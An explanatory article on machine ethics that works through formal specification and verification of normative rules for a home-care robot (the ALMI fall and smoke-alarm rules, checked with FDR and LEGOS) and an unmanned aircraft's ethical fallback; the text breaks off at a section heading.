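# Giving robots moral judgement: formal specification and its alternatives

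## What makes a robot's decision a moral one

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose conduct people can accept as morally right. Philosophers and computer scientists both work on it, and much of their work concerns robots, which move among people, sense what they do and act on them physically. Whether the machine is a household robot, a driverless car or an armed drone, somebody has to decide what it ought to do and then get it to do that.

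Engineers on ALMI, a research project on assisted living, prototyped a care robot for the home of a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot can help cook pasta, and it can call emergency support when its software detects the user on the floor. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use it as their running example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, and they consider the case where the user has fallen but does not agree to a call.

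Software first has to turn camera images into the statement that a human is on the floor, and the sound of a voice into the statement that the user does not assent. The robot then has to place the call or hold back. Calinescu and colleagues list detecting the fall, checking for assent and making the call as separate capabilities, and none of them settles whether to call. The user may be embarrassed but unhurt, with every right to be left alone, or she may have broken a hip and be refusing because hospitals frighten her. A robot with perfect sensors for posture and speech would still face that choice. Perception can also require moral judgement, since a speech recogniser cannot establish whether "no" from a confused person counts as a refusal.

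Moral judgement means deciding what ought to happen when the context matters and no single answer is plainly correct. A norm is a standard of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, such as asking an adult before calling strangers to help her. The fallen user's robot has at least two norms to consider (respect her wishes, get her help), and they conflict.

### Which situations need moral judgement

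Many machines affect people's welfare without making moral decisions. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017) argued that a machine needs moral competence where the situation is ambiguous, where it must read a human social context, and where there is no single correct answer. A cash machine doesn't need moral competence, because nobody doubts what the right sum is and the machine only has to check its data. An autopilot doesn't need it either, although hundreds of lives depend on the landing, because it has to read its physical surroundings rather than a social context, and everyone on board wants the same outcome.

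A robot minding a child has to make moral decisions. Suppose a four-year-old climbs onto a garden wall. She may be playing, showing off to her brother, or about to hurt herself. The robot could stop her, praise her or just stand closer. Careful parents would disagree about what it should do, and the same parent might choose differently on another day.

Sharkey's test classifies situations by the kind of thinking they require, regardless of how much is at stake. By this test, a robot doesn't need moral judgement to refrain from stealing a patient's money, even though theft is clearly a moral matter. That seems acceptable as long as nobody treats the test as a definition of morality.

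A machine can also move from one side of the test to the other, when what looks like a check of data becomes a question about someone's circumstances. The philosopher Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California, and near the Pacific coast his credit card stopped working at a petrol pump. The card company's computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home with no purchases in between. Allen telephoned, and a human agent listened to his story and removed the flag. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, grant that a tank of petrol is a small thing, but ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

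### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines into four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. His example is the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine, has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons from them. It can handle a variety of situations and reasonably resolve conflicts between its principles. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). The standard example is a normal adult human.

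Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, but in 2009 he could illustrate them only with examples from science fiction. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, count a machine as explicitly ethical if normative premises appear directly in its programming or reasoning. A care robot with one rule about assent would meet that definition but not Moor's, because it handles a single situation and works nothing out. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree, so readers can learn rather little from a claim to have built an "explicit ethical agent" until the builder describes the range of situations the agent can handle.

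The fourth kind raises questions about machine minds that engineers can mostly postpone. Allen and colleagues deliberately set these questions aside. Their goal is artificial morality, meaning getting machines to act as if they were moral agents, and people can pursue it whatever they believe about machine consciousness.

### Where the standard comes from, and how it gets in

A robot that acts as if it were a moral agent still needs a standard of right conduct. Moral philosophers offer three main families of theory. Under rule-based (deontological) theories, whether an act is right depends on whether it fits the rules or duties that apply. Under outcome-based (consequentialist) theories, it depends on how much well-being the act produces. Under character-based (virtue) theories, it depends on whether the act displays the dispositions of a good person, such as benevolence or courage.

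If a user has fallen and refuses an ambulance, a robot that follows deontology might respect the refusal as a duty owed to a competent adult. A consequentialist robot might compare the harm of an untreated fracture with that of an unwanted ambulance, and one based on virtue ethics might do what a kind and patient nurse would do. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that researchers had seldom tried virtue ethics, partly because rules are easier to compute than character traits.

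Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach discussed the engineering side in *Artificial morality* (2005), and Wallach and Allen developed it further in their book *Moral Machines*. They distinguish top-down approaches, which start from stated principles, from bottom-up ones, in which the machine learns its standards from examples or experience. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) give an example of each in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*. In the top-down example, a program has a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and chooses the least unethical available action by that ranking. In the bottom-up example, a program learns which of two actions is more moral from trainers who reward the right choice and penalise the wrong one.

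A hybrid approach starts with some rules or values and modifies them. Susan and Michael Anderson's medical advice program is a fair example. The Andersons took its duties from medical ethics, which is a top-down method, but let the program learn from cases how to weigh those duties against each other, which is bottom-up. Wallach and Allen discuss the program among top-down systems, while Charisi and colleagues classify the Andersons' later work with machine learning as bottom-up.

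One advantage of top-down methods is that people can read the principles before the robot acts on them. But *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends these methods for contexts where ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers, and those are close to the contexts that fail Sharkey's test. If that is right, stated principles work best where a robot least needs moral judgement.

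### Why Asimov's First Law is not a specification

The most famous top-down standard comes from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, who gave his robots three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. People understand these laws at once, but a programmer who tries to implement them gets stuck on the term "human being" in the First Law.

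"Harm" has to be defined as something a machine can detect. Charisi and colleagues point out that sensors produce continuous values but reasoning needs discrete, true-or-false statements, and that there are many ways to convert one into the other. A designer might decide that harm has occurred when a person's body stays within forty centimetres of the floor for twenty seconds. The robot would then detect most falls, but it would also flag people doing yoga and miss someone having a stroke in an armchair. This definition also covers only immediate physical injury, and Sharkey notes that people can suffer psychological trauma, emotional upset and injuries that take years to appear.

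The First Law's ban on harm through "inaction" needs limits, because at any moment a robot is failing to prevent nearly everything that is going wrong in the world. Moor observes that the law, applied thoroughly, might oblige robots to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and that a robot assistant might obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. To prevent this, a designer has to decide whose harm counts and how near, soon and probable it must be, none of which the law specifies. The law does not help the fallen user's robot either, because calling an ambulance against her will may harm her and so may standing by.

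Engineers have nevertheless put the laws into a real machine. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes how Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot numerical penalties for predicted violations, the largest for the First Law and the smallest for the Third. The robot's ethics depended on these numbers, which the programmers chose. Nallur calls the result extremely fragile, since a typing error in the numbers could reverse the robot's priorities without stopping the program.

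A narrower rule works much better. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes a healthcare robot that must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the undressed user is also highly distressed. The second "unless" is easy to misread in English. The rewritten rule gives exactly one response for every combination of dress and distress: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, leave them closed; otherwise, open them. The robot still needs some way to recognise distress, and a person still had to decide that distress outweighs modesty.

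### Checking a small system by machine

The curtain rule is close to being a formal specification, which is a statement of required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a machine can check it. The checking is easiest to follow on a much simplified fall robot, which has four states and starts in Watching.

| State | User on floor | User has refused | Robot calling | What can happen next |
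|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | no | no | no | nothing changes (Watching), or the user falls (Asking) |
| Asking | yes | no | no | the user says yes (Calling) or no (Waiting) |
| Waiting | yes | yes | no | the user stays down (Waiting) or gets up (Watching) |
| Calling | yes | no | yes | the call continues (Calling) |

Two requirements look reasonable. The robot should never call while the user is refusing, and no user should lie on the floor for ever without a call. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, expresses them exactly. $G$ means "at every point" and $F$ means "now or at some later point":

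$$G\,\neg(\text{refused} \wedge \text{calling})$$

$$G\,(\text{floor} \rightarrow F(\neg\text{floor} \vee \text{calling}))$$

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of a stated property. From Watching, the search reaches Asking, and from there Waiting and Calling. No row of the table has "yes" under both refused and calling, so the first requirement holds. The second requirement concerns whole histories, so the checker also looks for endless paths. It finds one that violates the requirement, in which the robot goes from Watching to Asking to Waiting and then stays in Waiting forever. The user has refused and cannot get up, and the robot waits beside her. The checker reports this path so the engineers can see how the failure happens.

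They could add a timer that ends the wait and makes the call anyway. The second requirement would then hold, but the first would fail, because the timer creates a fifth state in which the robot is calling after the user has refused. No program can satisfy both requirements, because if a user keeps refusing and never gets up, the second requires a call that the first forbids. The checker cannot determine which requirement should give way, or after how many minutes, so somebody has to choose.

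Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. This is useful because, according to Nallur, any later deviation from a proven property must be an engineering mistake, which engineers can correct. But verification does not show that the specification is right. Calinescu and colleagues therefore have ethicists, lawyers, users and others settle the rules before the machine is verified. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives such rules a precise logical form, also maintains that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

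Verification also cannot detect problems that the model leaves out. The toy model assumes that a user who has fallen answers yes or no, but a real user may be unconscious and not answer. With the timer in place, the checker would certify that every fallen user eventually gets up or has a call made for them. The actual robot's timer starts only after a refusal, so the robot would keep asking an unconscious user. Nallur similarly argues that verifying an autonomous aircraft's ethical choices assumes a context that the designers foresaw.

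Researchers have tried several methods on situations like the fallen user's. Some write norms as SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), of the form "when this happens, do that, unless...", and check them formally. Others verified the decision program of an unmanned aircraft. Winfield's robots simulate the outcomes of their actions before they move. Ronald Arkin designed an ethical governor, a component that checks a military robot's proposed actions and blocks or replaces those it classifies as impermissible. The Andersons' software learned a principle from cases that people had judged, while other agents learn norms from stories, human feedback and rewards. Newer robots run on language models, and their developers give them a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. Some scholars study the designers instead, through ethnography (prolonged observation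 and interviews in a group's own setting) and through the pictures, diagrams and code that designers produce. Sharkey would rather keep robots out of roles that need moral judgement.

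## A home-care robot with formally checked rules

The ALMI robot is built on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, made by PAL Robotics. Its developers worked with prospective users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center in Barcelona to choose its two jobs, the cooking and the emergency calls. Calinescu and colleagues use the robot to illustrate a five-stage process. Developers list what the robot can perceive and do, write rules for it with stakeholders, check the rules for faults, build the rules into the robot, and verify that its design obeys them. If a stage fails and going back to an earlier one doesn't help, they stop developing the robot.

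The standard of right conduct starts with documents such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act. These tell developers to respect human autonomy, but they don't settle whether a robot may phone for an ambulance. The first two stages of the process are meant to answer such specific questions.

### How autonomy becomes a sensor reading

In the first stage the developers list the robot's capabilities. Some are events, which happen at a moment and have capitalised names, such as `HumanOnFloor` and `CallEmergencySupport`. The others are measures, which the robot can look up whenever it needs them, such as `userOccupied`. The list depends on norms as well as hardware. A camera that detects falls also films visitors, so privacy norms apply, and a duty of care towards an unwell user means the robot needs a way to summon a person. ALMI's developers added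 the measure `humanAssents`, which tells the robot whether the user agrees to a call, based on the ethical frameworks.

In the second stage, the ethicists, lawyers, users and other stakeholders turn principles into rules. They pick the principles that matter for this robot, choose a concrete stand-in, or proxy, for each one, and then look for a capability that can deliver it. For human autonomy, the proxy is assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition.

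Replacing autonomy with assent loses information, and so does reducing assent to a sensor reading. Autonomy is a person's authority over her own life and covers wishes she expressed long before she fell, while assent covers one act at one moment. A user who told her daughter last year that she never wants to go back to hospital has exercised her autonomy, but the robot has no record of that wish. The sensor reading is cruder still because `humanAssents` can only be true or false. A firm "no", a groan, silence and a reply that the recogniser can't make out all count as false.

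The formal rules also leave out the time a person needs to answer. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure as a query whose answer is always available immediately, but a frightened person on the kitchen floor may need half a minute to decide. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch between people, who treat consent as something to renew over days or weeks, and a robot, which processes its sensor data in fractions of a second.

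In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) first write human values down as goals, next to the goals that describe what the system is for, and then derive the rules from both. Their example is a network of medical sensors that patients wear. This approach should help people trace a rule back to the value behind it, though somebody still has to choose the proxy.

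### Three rules and the word "unless"

The stakeholders write the rules in a small formal language that stays close to English. Its general pattern is:

```
when TRIGGER and CONDITION then RESPONSE within TIME
unless EXCEPTION then OTHER RESPONSE
```

A rule must have a trigger, which is an event, and a response. It can also have a condition and an exception, both statements about measures. The exception, or "defeater", follows the word "unless". Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for ALMI.

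| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `MealTime` | `InformUser` within 10 minutes | `userOccupied`, then `RemindLater` |
| R2 | `SmokeDetectorAlarm` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 2 minutes | no exception |
| R3 | `HumanOnFloor` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes | not `humanAssents`, then not `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes |

R1 has the robot tell the user that it's time to eat, and postpones the reminder if she is busy. R3 requires a call after a fall, but if she doesn't assent, it forbids the call for four minutes. The paper doesn't explain why the limit is four minutes. The rule language requires every ban to have a time limit, because an open-ended ban would permanently disable the capability. A rule therefore can't forbid the robot from ever calling against her will, only from calling for a set number of minutes.

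When more than one of a rule's defeaters applies, the last one in the chain takes effect. If that defeater has no response, it cancels the whole rule. Even specialists can forget these conventions. Getir Yaman and colleagues studied a robot that helps people dress, with a rule that it must call support within one minute of a fall, "unless not `assentToSupportCalls`", "unless `emergency`". They explain the rule as requiring the user's assent except in an emergency. But as printed, the emergency defeater comes last and has no response, so an emergency cancels the duty to call, and a robot that ignored a badly injured user would comply. Their verification tool correctly confirmed that the robot's design satisfies this rule, but that doesn't show that the robot would call for help in an emergency. Adding "then `SupportCalled` within 1 minute" after `emergency` would make the rule match the explanation.

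The stakeholders who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to a chain of if-then-else clauses because they found rules with several exceptions easier to read that way. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, which rewrote the curtain rule, uses if-then-else because it leaves less room for ambiguity. The dressing robot's fall rule is one reason to favour the rewrite.

### A fall followed by a smoke alarm

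R2 and R3 can conflict, even though each of the three rules looks sensible on its own. Suppose the user falls while cooking and refuses help, and a minute later the smoke alarm goes off. Calinescu and colleagues give the length of R3's ban as four minutes in their table of rules, but as three minutes when they explain the conflict. The timeline uses the table's figure.

| Minutes since the fall | What happens | R3 (fall) | R2 (smoke) |
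|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the user falls and refuses help | forbids a call until minute 4 | not active |
| 1 | the smoke alarm sounds | still forbids a call | requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | R2's deadline arrives | still forbids a call | broken if the robot hasn't called |
| 4 | R3's ban ends | permits a call | a minute too late |

No program can obey both rules when R2's two minutes fall entirely inside R3's four, which requires the alarm to sound within about two minutes of the fall. The paper puts this danger period at three minutes, but if the alarm sounded two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot would still have thirty seconds to call after the ban ended.

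A checker that compares rules two at a time finds this conflict. It translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that run side by side, in which the event tock marks the passing of one unit of time. An event that two rules share, such as `CallEmergencySupport` for R2 and R3, can happen only if both allow it. The FDR model checker searches everything the pair can do for a deadlock, a point where nothing can happen and time cannot pass. R2 and R3 reach one at minute 3, when R2 lets no more time pass without a call and R3 allows no call. The same software also looks for milder deadlocks, in which time can pass but nothing else can ever happen, and for redundant pairs, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

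Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. If an alarm sounds after the fall, the robot then always has at least a minute in which it can call, so the conflict the checker found disappears. But the change also makes a refusal count for less when there's no fire, because the robot can override a user who refuses help after one minute instead of four.

### The user who can't answer

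R3 has another fault that comparing it with R2 would not reveal. An unconscious user can't assent, so `humanAssents` is false and the robot must not call for the first four minutes. After that it may call, but no rule requires it to.

A different checker, LEGOS, examines the rule set as a whole. It translates every rule into a logical formula about events and their times. R2, for instance, becomes the statement that for every alarm $a$ there is a call $c$ such that

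$$\text{time}(a) \le \text{time}(c) \le \text{time}(a) + 2$$

The program then searches for a history of events that makes all the formulas true together. Stakeholders can add descriptions of what they want to remain possible and what they want to prevent. Write $L$ for the set of histories that the rules allow, $P$ for the histories that contain some desired behaviour, and $C$ for those that contain some harmful one. The rules are over-restrictive if

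$$L \cap P = \emptyset$$

which means that the robot can't do the desired thing without breaking a rule. They are insufficient if

$$L \cap C \neq \emptyset$$

because it can then do the harmful thing while obeying all of them.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a fault that appears only when three statements are considered together. One rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall. Another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. These rules are compatible, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, and the stakeholders also want it to be able to stay with a fallen patient for at least 30.

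ALMI should call for help promptly when a person on the floor is unresponsive, but R3 forbids this. Calinescu and colleagues therefore add a measure, `userResponsive`, which the robot could obtain by asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained perception system to detect a reply. With both repairs, the rule becomes R3′. It requires a call within four minutes of a fall unless the user is responsive and doesn't assent, in which case it forbids a call for one minute.

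R3′ handles the unconscious user properly, but it does less for the user who is awake, refuses help and may have broken her hip. For one minute the robot must not call, and after that the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the outcome depends on the rest of the robot's program. A deaf user who doesn't hear the question might count as unresponsive, and R3′ would then require a call she had no chance to refuse. LEGOS could test for this case too, but only after somebody had thought of it.

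### Moving the alarm to before the fall

In the published example, the fall comes first and the alarm second. Neither paper works through the reverse order for R3′, but Feng and colleagues' definitions are exact enough to apply by hand.

Suppose the alarm sounds at 12:00:00, giving the robot two minutes to call. At 12:01:30, before it has called, the user falls. She is awake and says no. R2 requires a call by 12:02:00, but R3′ forbids one until 12:02:30. Feng and colleagues call this a situational conflict, a history in which the robot has broken no rule but which it can't continue without breaking one. It arises whenever the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot hasn't called by then.

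This conflict is milder than the original one. A robot that phones as soon as it hears a smoke alarm avoids it, but R2 permits a delay, and a robot carrying a pan of boiling water might well delay the call. Another exception in R3′ could lift the ban if a smoke alarm is already sounding, but that exception would need an additional measure.

Getir Yaman and colleagues report a conflict with the same structure for a firefighting drone. If its battery is critically low and the air is cool, the drone must fly home within a minute, but after sounding its alarm it must not fly home for five minutes. In the checker's counterexample, the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, and a deadlock follows 47 seconds later. The pairwise method can therefore catch a ban that begins during a countdown, and running it again on R3′ should expose the smoke-alarm case.

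### From the rules to a running robot

In the fourth stage, the developers build the rules into the robot in two ways. They label its training data so that it includes cases that comply with the rules and cases that don't, such as falls with and without assent. They also install guardrails, software that monitors the robot's perceptions and blocks actions that a rule forbids. Because the guardrails are separate from the main program, developers can change them when a consent policy changes, without retraining the whole robot.

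This stage can introduce new discrepancies. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for R3′ as blocking an emergency call unless the user assents or something of higher priority applies, such as a smoke alarm. That priority would resolve the 12:01:30 case, but it isn't in the rules, so a check of the rules alone would miss it. The description also omits `userResponsive`, so taken literally it would again stop the robot from calling for an unconscious user. It is probably only a loose summary, but a programmer who worked from it would reintroduce a fault that the previous stage had removed.

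The fifth stage checks the robot's design against the rules. Engineers draw the control software as a diagram in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. FDR then searches for any behaviour that breaks a rule. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a team that has accidentally made the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. FDR returns a trace, a list of events in order.

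The trace begins at mealtime and measures time in tocks, each standing for one minute. The user isn't busy, so the robot tells her about the meal and starts to fetch ingredients one tock later. She then falls. Three tocks pass before the robot abandons the ingredients, and two more before it checks for her assent. She agrees and the robot calls for help, five minutes after the fall, but the rule allows only four. An untimed demonstration might have looked like a success because the user got the help she wanted, but the trace lets the engineers see which delay to remove.

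The model is based on the assumption that `HumanOnFloor` happens when a person is on the floor. Once a RoboChart design has passed its checks, other tools can generate code from it, which reduces the risk of copying errors but doesn't make the camera better at detecting a person on the floor. The project's demonstration video shows the robot responding to a simulated fall. Calinescu and colleagues report no trial of a robot following R3′ in somebody's home.

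### What the checkers found in other people's rules

The checkers have also worked on sets larger than these three sample rules. For the study by Feng and colleagues, eight people (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including a drone that detects tree diseases and a system that directs patients through emergency-department triage. They reviewed the rules by hand before running LEGOS on them.

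The software took roughly 20 to 50 seconds per system on a laptop. The study's abstract gives a total of 62 problems, but its table of results adds up to 68: 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 gaps that could allow some harmful behaviour. The stakeholders dismissed another six warnings as spurious. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures that describe the surroundings. This is probably why a careful manual review had missed them.

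ALMI had the largest rule set, with 39 rules. In 30 seconds, LEGOS found three conflicts and one real gap in these rules, and gave one spurious warning. To fix the conflicts and the gap, the stakeholders added four rules and one definition and deleted one rule.

The stakeholders sometimes needed a long discussion to decide whether a gap was real. In one case, they debated whether it's bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. LEGOS could show that the rules allowed this, but the stakeholders then had to argue about autonomy and safety much as they would have without the software.

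The evidence is limited because all eight stakeholders are co-authors of the study and no comparison group debugged the same rules without the tool, although Feng and colleagues kept the stakeholders separate from the people who built it. The method also detects only situational conflicts in which one obligation directly blocks another, so others may remain after a clean result. Still, the tool found 20 conflicts that remained after a manual review, which is strong evidence that it helps. The stakeholders wished they'd had it from the start and thought it would have saved them at least ten hours. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor version in which people write their rules, choose what to check and see the cause of each fault highlighted.

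Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the pairwise checker on two systems, the firefighting drone and the dressing robot, with five experts from ethics, law, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote rules and the researchers added some, making 17 for the drone and 21 for the dressing robot. The checker found eight conflicts and 22 redundancies in the drone's rules, and three conflicts and six redundancies in the dressing robot's. The experts confirmed all these findings. Many were mundane, because several experts had written nearly the same rule, sometimes using different names for the same capability.

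The researchers then checked the drone's design against two rules and the dressing robot's against five, and each design broke one. The dressing robot's design required a support call to go through within a minute of a fall. Another rule reserved two minutes for a second attempt whenever the user abandoned dressing, and blocked support calls in the meantime. If the user fell and abandoned dressing at the same time, the robot could not meet both requirements. A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, and the agreed fix was to relax it.

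Pairwise checking should be practical for rule sets of this size. Only pairs of rules that share an event need comparing, which meant 49 of the 210 possible pairs for the dressing robot's 21 rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical robot to need tens of rules, not hundreds. If that estimate is too low, the rules will probably become too many for people to read and agree on before they become too many for a computer to check.

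### Degrees of distress, and help from language models

Both checkers treat a measure such as `humanAssents` or `userUnderDressed` as either true or false. To improve on this, *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* applies fuzzy logic to its curtain rule. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

The robot decides whether the user is dressed by adding up scores she has given to types of clothing. In the worked example, a dress scores 1, trousers 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and jewellery 0, and the threshold for being dressed is 0.8. A shirt and trousers total 0.9, so she counts as dressed. In another example, a single sock and a hat total 0.23, which is too low. Users can set the numbers differently, so this part of the method reflects their own views in a way that a fixed definition can't.

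Distress is harder to score. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature and estimates how well each fits a category such as "high" or "medium". A table of rules assigns a distress level $D_i$ to each combination of categories, with 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The weight $w_i$ of a combination is the fit of its worst-fitting reading, and the final score is a weighted average:

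$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i D_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The robot opens the curtains if the distress score is above 0.6, even though the user is undressed. In the worked example the score is 0.635, so the curtains open. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* interprets this score as high distress, but it is closer to the medium value of 0.5 than to the high value of 0.8. If the designer had set the threshold halfway between those values, at 0.65, the curtains would have stayed closed. The method turns a vague word into a number, but the designer still makes the moral decision by choosing the threshold. The method has also been applied only to a worked example, without a trial on a robot or with users. A fast pulse may come from climbing the stairs rather than from distress.

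The stakeholders in the study by Feng and colleagues wanted the software to suggest repairs as well as find faults. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) brought language models into this kind of work, and Calinescu and colleagues mention a newer tool in which a language model helps people understand and fix the faults that the pairwise checker reports. This combination makes sense because a model can propose a new defeater in seconds and the formal checker can test whether it creates a new conflict. But neither can establish that the proposal is right. A model might well have suggested cutting the ban on calls from four minutes to one, and the change would have passed the check.

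### Situations that nobody listed

The most serious objection to this approach is that nobody can know when a rule set is complete. Calinescu and colleagues raise it themselves and quote Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances". Some philosophers go further and deny that morality can be codified at all, but even if they are wrong, engineers still cannot know whether their rules are complete. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls complete requirements a prerequisite for verification, but notes that what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation is very difficult to write down as requirements.

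The results from the nine systems support the objection. LEGOS found gaps in every one of them after experts had reviewed the rules by hand, and in 60 per cent of the repairs the stakeholders added a rule. LEGOS also checks the rules only against a list of harmful behaviours that people supply, so it does not detect a harm that is missing from both.

When no rule covers a situation, the robot follows its ordinary program. The three sample rules cover falls and smoke alarms but not choking, so if a user started to choke at the table, the robot could carry on with the pasta.

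Calinescu and colleagues have three replies. One is that defeaters make rules easy to revise, because people can add exceptions without rewriting the rule underneath. R3′ is clearly better than R3. But a defeater only covers an exception that somebody has already thought of, and each new defeater may need a new measure that can fail in its own way, as `userResponsive` does for the deaf user.

They also propose deliberation, in which stakeholders negotiate which values take priority for a particular robot and agree on formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. Deliberation is the right place to settle whether a refusal should hold for one minute or four. The stopping criteria don't exist yet, and the paper lists them among the open problems. Even a group that agreed on everything could not anticipate each user's preferences, which may become known only once the robot is in the user's home.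 Calinescu and colleagues want future robots to adjust their rules to such preferences while they run, but say that how to do this and keep the formal guarantees remains unsolved.

Calinescu and colleagues' last response is that developers should cancel the project if the stakeholders can't agree, if the robot would need a capability that nobody can build or afford, or if removing a troublesome capability leaves it useless. They count cancellation as a good outcome, which few engineering methods do. This matters because a team that can't detect unconsciousness reliably would have to give up the fall rule or the robot. But developers will cancel only if somebody notices a failure. A missing rule for the choking user causes none, so a robot without one could pass all five stages.

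## An unmanned aircraft whose ethical choices were verified

Programmers can prepare a machine for situations its rules don't cover by giving it a way to compare courses of action they never wrote down. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) designed such a fallback for an unmanned aircraft and verified that the aircraft's decision program followed it.

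The problem came from aviation law. In their earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out that regulators expect a human pilot to know the Rules of the Air and also to break them when that would save a life. The second expectation doesn't have to be written down for a human pilot, but an aircraft that flies itself needs it in the program, and a regulator asked to certify the aircraft needs evidence that the program works.

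### How a BDI agent picks a plan

A BDI agent makes the aircraft's high-level decisions. It is a program that chooses plans based on explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now, each with a stack of steps still to carry out. Programmers supply a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, such as a new goal; a guard, which lists what the agent must believe for the plan to apply; and a body, which contains the steps.

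In each cycle, the agent carries out the next step of an intention, checks its sensors and messages for new beliefs, and moves on to another intention. When a step creates a new goal, the agent collects the plans whose trigger and guard match, selects one and adds its steps to the stack. The agent only decides what to do, such as turn right, and separate control software flies the manoeuvre.

Dennis and her colleagues wrote a programming language called Ethan that extends this cycle. They assume the plans in the library are ethical by default, because earlier verification had shown such plans follow the Rules of the Air. The agent therefore does no ethical reasoning in ordinary flight. In Moor's terms, it is an implicit ethical agent that becomes an explicit one in an emergency.

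The ethical reasoning starts when no plan in the library fits, or when the agent has tried all the plans that fit and none has worked. Ethan rules out each plan that the agent has already used for its current goal. When no plans are left, the agent sends an external planner the goal and a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the situation. The planner returns new plans, each annotated with the concerns it risks violating, and the agent picks the least bad one according to a ranked ethical policy.

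### An intruder on a collision course

In one of the team's three test scenarios, the aircraft is cruising when its sensors detect another aircraft approaching head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns the aircraft right and waits. The other aircraft, whose pilot may be malicious or badly trained, keeps approaching. The agent has used its only plan for avoiding a collision, so it requests more from the planner, which returns three.

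| New plan | What it risks | Ranks of the violations |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | breaking the turn-right rule | 2 |
| Return to base | colliding with an aircraft | 4 |
| Emergency landing | breaking the 500-foot rule, hitting objects on the ground, colliding with an aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

A higher rank means a worse violation. Dennis explains how the agent compares two plans in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides from 2021. The agent ignores any concern that both plans would violate, then prefers the plan whose worst remaining violation ranks lower. If the two rank equally, it prefers the plan that violates fewer concerns.

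The agent chooses to turn left because that plan's only violation has rank 2. The intruder matches this turn too, which leaves an emergency landing or a return to base. Both risk a collision with an aircraft, so that risk doesn't affect the choice. The emergency landing would also break the 500-foot rule and might hit something on the ground, while returning to base has no other violations. The agent returns to base, and in the scenario this works.

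The comparison depends on whether a plan risks violating a concern, but not on how likely or serious the violation would be. An aircraft with this policy would wreck any amount of equipment to avoid a tiny chance of hitting somebody, and would treat the risk of hitting one person the same as the risk of hitting a crowd.

### What the model checker established

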